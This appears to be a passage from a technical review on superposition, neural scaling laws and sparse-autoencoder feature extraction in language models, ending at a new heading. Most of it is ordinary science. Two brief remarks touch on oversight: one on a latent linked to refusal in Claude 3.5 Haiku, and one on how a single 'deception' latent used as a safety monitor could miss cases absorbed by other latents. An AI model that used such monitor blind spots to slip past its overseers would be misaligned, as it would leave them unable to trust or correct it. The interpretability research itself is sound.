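This has the same form as the compressed-sensing widths in the previous section. The constant in front, which happens to be 1 for these feature values, is unreliable, because the general formula implies that the critical width rises when active values are more spread out, whereas in trained models it falls. The trained models in this example represent every feature at widths from 350 upwards, so 265 is the right order of magnitude but may be somewhat low. The dependence on $k$ is more reliable. When the researchers changed the number of active features and divided each width by $k\ln(d/k)$, the transitions occurred at about the same rescaled width.

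### What changes at the critical width

The number of features per dimension peaks near the transition. Below it, the approximate theory gives a constant ratio of $1/(p\ln(1/p))$ with $p = k/d$, or about 38 features per dimension here, but in the trained models the ratio rises with width. The approximation requires $\ln(d/k)$ to be much larger than 1, and here it is only 5.3. Above the transition, all 10,000 features have vectors, so the ratio is $d/m$, which is 29 at a width of 350 and 10 at a width of 1,000. A falling ratio in larger models could therefore mean that they have run out of features to add, rather than that they use superposition less efficiently.

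Well below the critical width, most of the loss comes from dropped features, and the loss is proportional to $k$ and barely depends on width. Well above the critical width, the loss comes from interference, so doubling the width halves it and doubling $k$ nearly quadruples it. Here, random directions already keep the spread of the interference close to its minimum, but training improves on them slightly by skewing the interference towards negative values, which the ReLU removes.

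Real features are not equally common. In experiments where the $i$-th most common feature appeared with a frequency proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, the layer represented the common features first and gave them more of the available space. The critical width rose because the rarest features were represented only at larger widths, while the overall loss fell. A distinct transition occurred only up to an $\alpha$ of about 1. At $\alpha = 2$, the vector lengths varied smoothly from common to rare features, with no clear line between represented and dropped features. Word frequencies in natural language have an exponent near 1, so a language model might have no sharp transition even if the rest of the theory applied.

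### Weak and strong superposition

How fast the loss falls with width depends on whether the extra width adds features or reduces interference between features already represented. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, separated the two cases in a toy model by controlling superposition with weight decay, a training rule that shrinks the weights a little at every step. Positive weight decay pushes the vectors of rare features towards zero. For negative values, they changed the rule to pull every feature's vector towards length one. They counted a feature as represented if its vector was longer than 1/2. With enough positive decay, the model represented about as many features as it had dimensions, which they call weak superposition. With negative decay, it represented nearly all the features, which they call strong superposition. This worked for many distributions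 of feature frequency, so they could vary superposition and the data separately.

Under weak superposition, almost all the loss comes from features that the model leaves out. If it represents the $r$ most common features perfectly, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{4}{3}\sum_{i>r} p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the frequency of feature $i$. Suppose that $p_i$ is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ above 1, and that $r$ grows in proportion to the width. The sum then falls as $m^{-(\alpha-1)}$. With $\alpha = 1.2$, doubling the width cuts the loss by only 13%. Frequencies that fell exponentially or linearly with rank gave no power law at all, as the formula implies. The scaling law in this regime is a property of the data.

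Under strong superposition, the loss comes from interference. The squared error is proportional to the squared overlaps between directions, which average about $1/m$ for a model of width $m$, so the loss falls as $1/m$. Whether feature frequencies followed a power-law, exponential or linear distribution affected how large the loss was, but hardly affected how fast it fell. At the same width, models with stronger superposition had lower loss.

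The $1/m$ law fails when frequencies fall off steeply. Only about $m^2/2$ directions can all have overlaps as small as the Welch bound. In the trained models, roughly that many common features had vectors longer than 1, with overlaps near the bound, while rarer features had shorter vectors and larger overlaps. If the loss comes mainly from these rarer features, it depends on the total frequency beyond rank $m^2/2$ and falls as $m^{-2(\alpha-1)}$. Liu and colleagues found that the measured exponent was close to the larger of 1 and $2(\alpha-1)$, so the loss falls faster than $1/m$ when $\alpha$ is above 1.5.

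They did not derive this rule, and it is a little odd. When a loss has two parts that fall at different rates, the slower one normally dominates in the end, but here the exponent follows the faster one. They suggest that when feature frequencies fall off steeply, training prioritizes the common features so heavily that nearly all the remaining loss comes from rare ones.

Liu and colleagues' results also differ from the later theory on how the loss depends on $k$. They found the loss roughly proportional to $k$ at a fixed degree of superposition, while the theory gives $k^2$ above the critical width. The tests covered different conditions. The $k^2$ formula assumes many features are active at once, but with 1,000 features and $\alpha = 1$, no more than about 7.5 can be active on average, because no feature can be present on more than 100% of inputs.

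Liu and colleagues forced their toy model to represent every feature. *Emergent phases of superposition* finds that, without this pressure, a layer represents every feature only above a critical width, which depends on how many features are active at once. This is the paper's more important correction, because applying the $1/m$ law to trained language models requires a reason to think they are above that width.

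### The test on language models

To test the law on real models, Liu and colleagues used the tokens of the vocabulary as a set of known features. The output head, the final matrix that scores possible next tokens, has one row per token, so each row can serve as that token's direction. A vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens has to share a few thousand dimensions at most. The study covered four open model families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters.

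Three measurements fitted the strong-superposition account. The rows had substantial lengths, so the head represented all the tokens. Token frequencies followed a power law with $\alpha$ near 1, well below the steep range. The mean squared overlap between rows, scaled to length one, fell roughly as $1/m$.

They then fitted the models' losses on four text datasets with

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha_m}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{rest}},$$

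where the second term could differ between datasets and model families. Some of it is uncertainty in the text that no model can remove. The fitted exponent was $\alpha_m = 0.91 \pm 0.04$, close to the predicted value of 1.

A second estimate came from Chinchilla, a set of models that DeepMind trained to measure how loss depends on model size and data. In published fits, loss fell with the number of parameters to the power $0.35 \pm 0.02$. The number of parameters in those models grew as the width to the power $2.52 \pm 0.03$. Multiplying the two exponents gives a width exponent of $0.88 \pm 0.06$.

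### What the matching exponent supports

The results rule out one simple alternative, in which models represent only the most common tokens and drop the rest. With $\alpha = 1$ and a vocabulary of 50,000, doubling the width from 1,000 to 2,000 would then reduce the loss from dropped tokens by about 18%, but the size-dependent part of the measured loss falls by nearly half when width doubles.

The overlap measurement is much weaker evidence than it looks. Random directions already have a mean squared overlap of about $1/m$, close to the minimum, so an untrained output head would give a similar result. The measurement shows only that training has not bunched the head's rows together enough to raise the average overlap much.

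Tokens are also unusual features, because a language model has to score every token and so can't leave one out of the output head the way it could fail to learn a rare idea. The features inside the network may have quite different frequencies, and many may have no direction at all. Shi and colleagues accept that the measurements support an account of the output head, but say these don't identify what drives the loss throughout the network.

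Wider models in these families usually also have more layers. If Chinchilla's parameter count grew roughly as width squared times depth, doubling the width came with about 43% more layers. A fit that uses only width therefore includes the effect of those extra layers in its estimate of width's effect. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that the losses due to width and depth may shrink at similar rates because designers balance width and depth.

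Even a clean $1/m$ law wouldn't show that superposition is the cause. Liu and colleagues cite another toy model in which the loss also falls as $1/m$, because many parameters do the same noisy job and their errors average out. They object that this model applies mainly to networks with more capacity than they need. That may be right, but the exponent can't be used to test it. More convincing evidence would come from changing superposition in a language model while holding its size fixed. They point to nGPT, an architecture that keeps its weight rows at length one, much like their negative weight decay, and trains faster than a standard transformer. But nGPT also constrains the hidden states, so its advantage may have nothing to do with superposition.

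### Separating width, depth and training time

In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), from the same group, later fitted about 200 Chinchilla data points with separate terms for width, depth and the amount of training data. They found a width exponent of $0.98 \pm 0.08$ and a depth exponent of $1.2 \pm 0.3$. This is better evidence for a $1/m$ term than the earlier fits, which attributed the effect of depth to width.

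But the depth result also shows how little we can learn about a cause from an exponent. The paper attributes the depth term to averaging. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the middle layers changed the residual stream by similar small angles for 99.6% of tokens, and in deeper models each layer changed it by less. Neighbouring layers' changes were only weakly related. This looks like many layers making similar corrections with partly independent errors, which cancel as the corrections add up. The resulting loss falls as one over the number of layers, and overlapping features are not needed to explain it.

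Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combine these results into one formula:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0 + c_m\, m^{-1} + c_\ell\, \ell^{-1} + c_\tau\, \tau^{-1/3}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of layers, $\tau$ is training time weighted by the learning rate, and $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the loss that no model can avoid. They argue that the exponents are fixed and that the data and architecture change only the coefficients. They attribute the time term to softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities.

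The formula implies a best ratio of width to depth. A transformer has about $12m^2\ell$ parameters, and at a fixed total the loss is lowest when $m/\ell = c_m/(2c_\ell)$. Width and depth should then grow together, each as the cube root of the parameter count, so a model with a thousand times the parameters would be only ten times wider. For Chinchilla, the fitted optimum was about 64 dimensions per layer, but ratios from about 20 to 180 raised the avoidable part of the loss by less than 5%.

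If a developer also balances model size against training data to get the most from a fixed computing budget, the time, width and depth terms contribute to the avoidable loss in the ratio 3:2:1. On this account, interference causes a third of that loss, which is a sizeable share but far from a complete explanation of scaling laws.

The supporting fits vary in strength. Most of them fix the exponents at the predicted values, so they show that those values are compatible with the data but don't rule out others. Pythia has only eight models, and two were too small to use for the width and depth terms. In a third family, Farseer, width is exactly proportional to depth, so no fit can separate their effects.

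Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained small transformers in 152 shapes, at twelve parameter budgets from 300,000 to 50 million. The best depth grew as the budget to the power 0.46, faster than the one third implied by Liu and Gore's formula. Since parameters grow as depth times width squared, the best width grew only as the budget to the power 0.27. These models are tiny, and the formula is meant for large, well-trained ones, so the mismatch does not refute it, but it leaves open whether the same balance between width and depth holds across sizes.

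Superposition can also affect how quickly loss falls during training. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a toy model to reproduce a target with 1,024 features. When the model had a dimension for each feature, it learned the common features first and the rare ones much later. The speed of learning depended heavily on the feature frequencies, and in one case the loss fell only as time to the power −0.09. When the features had to share fewer dimensions, the model learned them in parallel, and the loss fell roughly as one over time for every distribution tested, until the model's width limited further improvement.

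That exponent does not carry over to language models. In four Pythia models, Liu and Gore measured time exponents between 0.31 and 0.37, close to the one third that they attribute to softmax. The more useful prediction may be that common and rare features should improve together if superposition controls training.

### New skills or cleaner features

The main rival account is that larger models do better because they learn new things. Michaud and colleagues proposed one version in 2023, the quantization model, in which a network learns discrete skills, starting with the most useful. A larger network has room for more skills, and its remaining loss comes from those it still lacks. If the usefulness of skills follows a power law, the loss does too. Liu and colleagues note that this model gives the same result as weak superposition, with skills in place of features.

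If each skill takes a fixed number of parameters and its frequency of use is proportional to its rank to the power $-\alpha$, the loss falls as the number of parameters to the power $-(\alpha - 1)$. An $\alpha$ of 1.35 therefore reproduces the Chinchilla exponent of 0.35. Researchers can't count skill frequencies directly as they can token frequencies, so they can easily choose an $\alpha$ that fits the observed exponent, but it is hard to test whether the account is correct.

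Liu and Gore suggest that both accounts may hold at different stages of training. Another group calculated an exponent of 0.14 to 0.19 for the amount of training data from the statistics of language, which matches early training. Later training follows a steeper curve, with an exponent near one third. Liu and Gore interpret this to mean that the properties of the data determine the rate of improvement while a model's predictions are still uncertain, and that softmax determines it once they become more certain.

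The accounts differ much more in what they imply about the number of features than in the loss curves they predict:

| Account | Source of the size-dependent loss | Features represented as width doubles | Features per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak superposition | Features left out | About double | Stays near 1 |
| Partial representation, below the critical width | Mostly features left out | At least double | Constant in theory, rising in trained toy models |
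| Strong superposition, with all features represented | Interference | No change | Halves |
| Quantization model | Skills not yet learned | Rises with total size | No prediction |

There is some evidence that real networks can be below their critical width. *Emergent phases of superposition* cites Sarkar and Deka, who trained narrow "student" models to imitate a language model. Below a width of order $k\log(d/k)$, the students' loss levelled off at a floor, which Sarkar and Deka attribute to dropped features. But the result leaves open whether a full-sized model is above or below its critical width, because a narrow student is not a typical language model.

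A language model could also combine the two cases. It might represent all the common features, so that extra width mostly reduces interference between them, while still lacking many rare ones. Adding the rare features would barely change the average loss, because a million features, each present on one token in a billion, would together appear on at most one token in a thousand. The loss could therefore follow the $1/m$ law closely even as the number of features kept growing. Counting those features requires extracting them from the activations, usually with learned dictionaries, which have their own scaling laws.

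## How are features extracted from a trained model?

In a toy model, the experimenter chooses the features and can look up their directions, but in a trained language model, researchers have to estimate the feature directions and values together from a large sample of activation vectors. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the dictionary-learning network mentioned earlier. Researchers call the entries of its dictionary latents because each entry is only an estimate and may not match any feature the model represents.

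### How a sparse autoencoder works

The first step is to choose a site, such as the residual stream after a particular layer, run the model on a large body of text and save the vector $h$ at each token. The studies below used between 100 million and 40 billion tokens. For a dictionary of $n$ latents, where $n$ is usually much larger than the width $m$, the original recipe then computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

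Each row of the encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ takes a reading of $h$ for one latent. Each column of the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one latent, usually with length one. The reconstruction $\hat h$ adds up these directions, weighted by the latents' values $z_1, \dots, z_n$. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda\,(z_1 + \dots + z_n).$$

The second term penalises activity in the latents. Without it, a dictionary could reconstruct every vector perfectly by assigning two latents to each coordinate, one for positive values and one for negative, but this would not help explain the vectors.

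In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the sparsity penalty with a hard limit called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. The autoencoder then trains on reconstruction error alone.

As a small example, a layer has width 2 and three latents with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$. The encoder uses the same directions and has no offsets, so for $h = (2, 1)$ the dot products give activations of 2, 1 and 2.2. With $k = 1$, only the largest activation is kept, which is that of latent 3. The reconstruction is then $\hat h = 2.2 \times (0.8, 0.6) = (1.76, 1.32)$, with a squared error of 0.16. A training step turns the direction of latent 3 slightly towards $(0.89, 0.45)$, the direction of $h$, and leaves the other two latents unchanged. If vectors along the direction of $h$ are common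 in the data, latent 3 eventually points in that direction.

With the penalty instead of TopK, and only latent 3 active, the loss is $0.16 + (2.2 - z_3)^2 + \lambda z_3$. This is lowest at $z_3 = 2.2 - \lambda/2$, so with $\lambda = 0.4$ the latent is 2.0 instead of 2.2, the value that fits best. The penalty shrinks every active latent in this way, even one with exactly the right direction, which was one reason for abandoning it.

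### Labels and scores

A dictionary has far too many latents for people to inspect, so language models do most of the labelling. One model reads passages on which a latent is strongly active and writes a short description. To test the description, a model uses it alone to predict the latent's activity on new passages. In detection scoring, the model identifies the passages that contain a token that activates the latent, and in fuzzing, it judges whether highlighted tokens are the ones that activate it.

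These scores can be high even when the description is bad. Gao and colleagues mention a unit that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An older method gives the description "the word stop" a high score, although that description covers many cases in which the unit is inactive. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that a low score is ambiguous too, because the problem may be the description and not the latent. People are no more reliable as judges if they see only the strongest examples. Shi and colleagues describe a test on the language model BERT in which annotators found a pattern in the top examples for 80% of individual coordinates and 82% of random directions.

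Other common scores measure how much of the variance of $h$ the dictionary explains, how well a few latents predict a named concept, and whether editing latents changes one fact without disturbing others. Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard collection of such tests, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found that two of its metrics should not be used. On synthetic data, one of them ranked a dictionary with the true features and exactly correct values below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries.

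### The 2023 demonstration

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) made SAEs popular with an early demonstration in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They had first tried to make neurons monosemantic by training models with very sparse activations, but the neurons stayed polysemantic because training favours polysemantic neurons when they give a lower loss. For example, suppose that four equally likely situations each call for a different next token, and the model has a single on-off neuron. If the neuron responds to one situation, the model predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it responds to two situations, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

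*Towards Monosemanticity* trained SAEs on 8 billion vectors of neuron activations from an ordinary one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, and most of the analysis used one with 4,096. The paper avoided the stronger sparse optimisation methods covered earlier because they might recover information that the model's own layers can't access. An SAE encoder is about as powerful as an MLP layer, so it is less likely to do this.

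One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. That share was 98% at high activations and 25% at the lowest. Ablating the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron was equivalent to the latent, and the closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. A second transformer trained from a different random seed had a similar latent, with a correlation of 0.91.

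To check that this was not a lucky pick, one author rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The ratings covered the full range of activation strengths, not just the top examples. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. The median latent scored 12, and anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The sample was small (162 latents and neurons), and there was only one rater.

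Replacing the neuron activations with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 79% of the MLP layer's contribution to lowering the loss. Most later work has kept the overall design and changed the way latents switch on or the training target. Shi and colleagues review the main variants:

| Variant | Change | Problem addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Gated | Separates whether a latent is active from how strongly | Shrinkage |
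| TopK | Keeps the $k$ largest readings at each token | Shrinkage, and indirect control of sparsity |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the largest readings across a batch of tokens | Simple and complex tokens get the same $k$ |
| JumpReLU | Learns an activation threshold for each latent | Latents compete for a fixed number of places |
| Matryoshka | Requires the first part of the dictionary to rebuild $h$ by itself | General latents give way to specific ones |
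| End-to-end | Trains on the model's output after $\hat h$ replaces $h$ | Effort spent on variance that the model ignores |

The last problem can be severe. At one site, an ordinary SAE spent 593 latents on a single high-variance direction that had almost no effect on the output after the first token. A variant trained partly on later layers and the output spent two. (Transcoders, which a later section covers, change the target again and predict a layer's output from its input.)

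### Splitting and absorption

Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, in a dictionary of 512 latents. They found three in a dictionary of 4,096 and many more in one of 16,384. They called this feature splitting and saw it as fairly harmless, because they thought a small dictionary summarises a larger set of true features and a bigger one gives more detail.

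But latents can also split when the data has no finer detail to find. Shi and colleagues cite a test on data made from two clusters in 100 dimensions, where a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents achieved a lower training loss than the best dictionary with two latents. Splitting in a larger dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model itself represents the finer distinction.

Absorption is harder to notice. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how SAEs on Google's Gemma-2-2B represent a word's first letter. One latent seemed to detect words starting with S, but it was inactive on "short". A separate latent for "short" was active there, and its direction included a small "starts with S" component. This component was about a fifth as large as in the main latent, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it supplied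 roughly the same amount. Ablating the "short" latent greatly weakened the model's preference for S as the first letter, but had no significant effect when the researchers removed the S component from the latent first.

The sparsity penalty causes absorption. Suppose that feature 1 is present on 25% of inputs and feature 2 on 5%, always together with feature 1. Both have value 1 and their directions are perpendicular. With one latent for each feature, the average penalty is $\lambda(0.25 + 0.05) = 0.30\lambda$. If latent 2 instead points along the sum of the two directions, and latent 1 is inactive whenever feature 2 is present, reconstruction is still perfect. Latent 2 now has the value $\sqrt2$, but latent 1 is active on only 20% of inputs, so the average penalty falls to $0.27\lambda$. The features in this example are not in superposition, so absorption is a fault of the method rather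 than a result of superposition in the model.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested. The average rate rose with both dictionary size and sparsity, reaching about 35% in some SAEs. Their measure covers only spelling, and it probably misses some cases because it counts only those where one latent clearly absorbs the feature. In another comparison, Matryoshka training cut the rate on the spelling task from 49% to 5% but reduced explained variance by two percentage points.

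### Different seeds, different latents

If an SAE found the model's own features, a second SAE trained on the same data from a different random start should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the latents of such SAEs and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They found that 42% of latents were shared for dictionaries of 32,768 latents on the small model Pythia-160M, and 30% for dictionaries of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. The drop can't be attributed to model size alone, because larger dictionaries on the same model also overlapped less.

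Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents had good descriptions, so a single training run misses interpretable latents that another would find.

How much SAEs agree with each other depends heavily on how they are trained. SAEs trained with the original penalty agree more than TopK ones. Shi and colleagues cite a 94% match between two dictionaries, though these had only 3,072 latents and the matching criterion was looser. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that its training runs were robust to the seed, but the dictionaries trained purely on the model's output still learned different latents each time.

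Latents that don't reappear across runs seem to matter less. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones.

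Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents of different runs span similar subspaces, which suggests that each run divides the same region differently. But these subspaces have an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's width, so a shared subspace leaves much about the individual latents undetermined.

### Dead latents and dark matter

Some latents die, meaning they stop activating during training. In a TopK SAE, a latent whose activation is never among the largest takes no part in the reconstruction, so training on the reconstruction error doesn't update it. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents in large dictionaries died without countermeasures. Starting the encoder as a copy of the decoder, and training dead latents to predict the remaining error, cut this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. In an earlier dictionary for Anthropic's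 Claude 3 Sonnet, only about 12 million of the 34 million latents were live, so a dictionary's stated size can be almost three times the number of latents in use.

Even the live latents leave part of $h$ unexplained, and researchers call this remainder dark matter. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues report a fitted formula for the unexplained share of the variance:

$$0.186 + 2.708\, n^{-0.317}.$$

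This gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million. By extrapolation, no dictionary of this kind would get below 19%. The size of the error at a token is largely predictable from $h$, and the same tokens tend to be hard for small and large dictionaries, so the remaining error isn't random noise. It may include rare features, shrinkage, and structure that is active too often for a sparse code to handle well.

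The part of a model's activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct can be small and still matter a great deal to the model. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent SAE, the recovered loss was 98.2% by the usual measure. That measure compares the reconstruction with zeroing the whole residual stream, which damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well. The patched model was only as good as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

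### Features that need more than one direction

An SAE represents each feature as a single direction, but some concepts seem to require a plane or a curve. Shi and colleagues review work by Engels and others that found the days of the week and the months arranged in circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, patching only the plane of the circle had most of the effect of patching the whole layer. GPT-2 has clean circles but answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly, so a clean circle alone doesn't show that the model can compute with it.

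A sparse dictionary splits a circle among several latents. If only one latent can be active at a time, seven evenly spaced latents leave up to 19% of a point's squared length unexplained, and 20 leave up to 2.4%. Training can therefore keep adding latents to a shape that has only two dimensions. In Llama 3.1 8B, SAEs of five designs all split shapes in a similar way. On the curve that represents years, most of them learned some latents for the decade and others for the last digit. Each latent had a sensible label, but a reader could not identify the curve from any single label.

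It is still unclear whether a circle of months is one two-dimensional feature or twelve ordinary features that overlap because they occur in similar contexts. The toy models of Prieto and colleagues, described earlier, produced such a circle from twelve separate words.

### Random models and frozen directions

A score that measures what a model has learned should be lower for an untrained model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, and scores fell close to chance.

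The likely explanation is that text is sparse and structured, and a random network preserves much of that structure. A latent for one particular word is easy to describe whether or not the network has learned anything. Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores didn't reflect. In the trained model, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random versions they still responded to only one or a few. This fits an earlier control by Bricken and colleagues, who shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and found many single-token latents but little else they could interpret. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers accepted the result but attributed part of it to the labelling method.

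A test with known answers separates trained transformers from random ones much better. SAE latents scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board on a transformer trained on chess games, against 0.01 on a random transformer. The SAE had therefore recovered learned structure, but it missed some, since simple supervised probes scored 0.98.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and restricted the SAE. They first tested ordinary SAEs on synthetic data that had 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at once. When some features were much more common than others, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones, and TopK recovered 43%. The layer was very crowded, since the sparse optimisation bound given earlier requires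 about 230 dimensions. Crowding doesn't fully explain the poor recovery, because when all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions and BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200.

They then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with parts fixed at random values. One version froze the decoder and another froze the encoder. A "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move, but only within a cosine of 0.8 of its random starting point. These are the results for BatchTopK at one layer, using the better of two random initialisations for each version:

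| SAE | Variance explained | Concept prediction from one latent | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The labelling scores were also close, at 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these tests don't prove that an SAE has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs themselves.

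That conclusion holds, but the baselines are not entirely random. The main comparison also uses the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on all of them. A latent with a frozen decoder direction still has a trained encoder, so training can still change when it activates. Soft-frozen directions can also move considerably. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with another, learned direction, almost thirty times the typical overlap between random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions. However, raising the minimum cosine to 0.95 lowered the editing score only to 0.68, so this freedom explains only part of the result.

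More demanding tests do show a difference between trained SAEs and those with a frozen decoder. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment on a known GPT-2 circuit in which researchers tried to reproduce the effect of changing the input by editing only a few latents. An SAE with a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained ones.

### What extracted latents are useful for

Latents have proved most useful when researchers don't know in advance what to look for. One example is SHIFT, a method for removing an unwanted cue from a classifier. In one test, a classifier learned to identify professions from short biographies, using data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person then read descriptions of the 67 latents in Pythia-70M that most affected the classifier, and switched off 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on the worst-affected group rose from 24% to 76%, while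 switching off 55 random latents had no effect. The person had to recognise that gender was irrelevant, but needed no new labelled data.

A single latent can also have a large effect on behaviour. On a set of 129 two-choice questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy fell from 100% to 48% when researchers added harmful intent to the prompts. Suppressing one latent associated with refusal raised it to 93%.

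For a concept that someone can name and illustrate with examples, simpler methods usually work better than SAE latents. In a benchmark of 500 concepts, steering with SAE latents scored 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 2. Steering along the difference between average activations with and without the concept scored 0.24, and asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.89. Later work closed much of the gap by choosing the latents more carefully, though prompting still worked better. At detecting concepts, SAE latents also did worse on average than logistic regression, even when labels were scarce or noisy.

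### What a latent is evidence of

If a latent's values follow a property on new text, at weak activations as well as strong ones, then the model's activations at that site contain information about the property in an easily readable form. Random transformers can pass this test for simple properties, so evidence that the model learned the property requires a comparison with an untrained copy. Evidence that the model uses it requires an intervention, such as the ablation of the "short" latent. (A later section sets out how much each kind of test can support.)

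An inactive latent is much weaker evidence about what the model represents than an active one. The "starts with S" latent was off for "short" although the model had the information and used it. A safety monitor built on a single "deception" latent could likewise miss the cases that a more specific latent had absorbed. The number of latents also doesn't measure the number of features. The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, and the two counts differ because some features split into several latents, some latents are dead, and some features are missed.

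## Does the number of features grow with model size?

The number of latents in an SAE doesn't show how many features a model represents, because researchers choose that number. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes SAEs for five of Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million to 27 billion parameters. At four depths in each model's residual stream, the SAEs come in the same four sizes, from about 16,000 latents to a million. If these sizes were feature counts, the smallest and largest models would represent the same number of features.

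Researchers have looked for less direct evidence by examining which concepts a dictionary contains, how fast its error falls as the dictionary grows, and how much dictionaries for different models overlap.

### How rare a concept can a dictionary contain?

Anthropic researchers trained the first very large dictionaries on a production model, Claude 3 Sonnet (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity*). They used the residual stream halfway through the model and dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. Each dictionary explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token. The share of dead latents rose with dictionary size, from 2% to 35% to 65%, which left about 1.0, 2.7 and 12 million live ones.

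Some of the "dead" latents may have been functional but rarely active. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it was inactive on a sample of 10 million tokens. A latent that activates on one token in 12 million has a 43% chance of being inactive throughout a sample of that size.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" tested which concepts had a latent by giving Claude 3 Sonnet short prompts such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and taking the five most active latents on the last token. Claude wrote a description of each latent, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them.

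Frequency in text explained most of the missing concepts. Templeton and colleagues compared how often the names of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods occur in text with whether each had a latent. A dictionary had a 50% chance of containing a concept whose frequency was slightly below one over the number of live latents. With 12 million live latents, that is a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens. When they rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves relating frequency to this chance nearly coincided for the three dictionaries. If the pattern holds for larger dictionaries, it would take about a billion live latents to capture a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

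This pattern would arise if the $i$-th most common concept had a frequency proportional to $1/i$, as is roughly true of words, and dictionaries learned more common concepts first. A dictionary with ten times as many live latents would then include concepts ten times rarer.

All three dictionaries describe the same layer of the same model, so the number of features stayed constant while the number of live latents grew more than tenfold. The larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, with no sign of a limit, so Claude 3 Sonnet probably represents more concepts than the largest dictionary contains. The model may still represent a concept that has no latent, but not necessarily with a separate direction. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, even if the dictionary had no latent for the city itself.

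The extra latents also included both finer versions of old latents and new ones. One San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest, which is the feature splitting described earlier. But the two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents with no nearby counterpart in the smallest. A total count of latents doesn't show how many are of each kind.

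### How error falls as the dictionary grows

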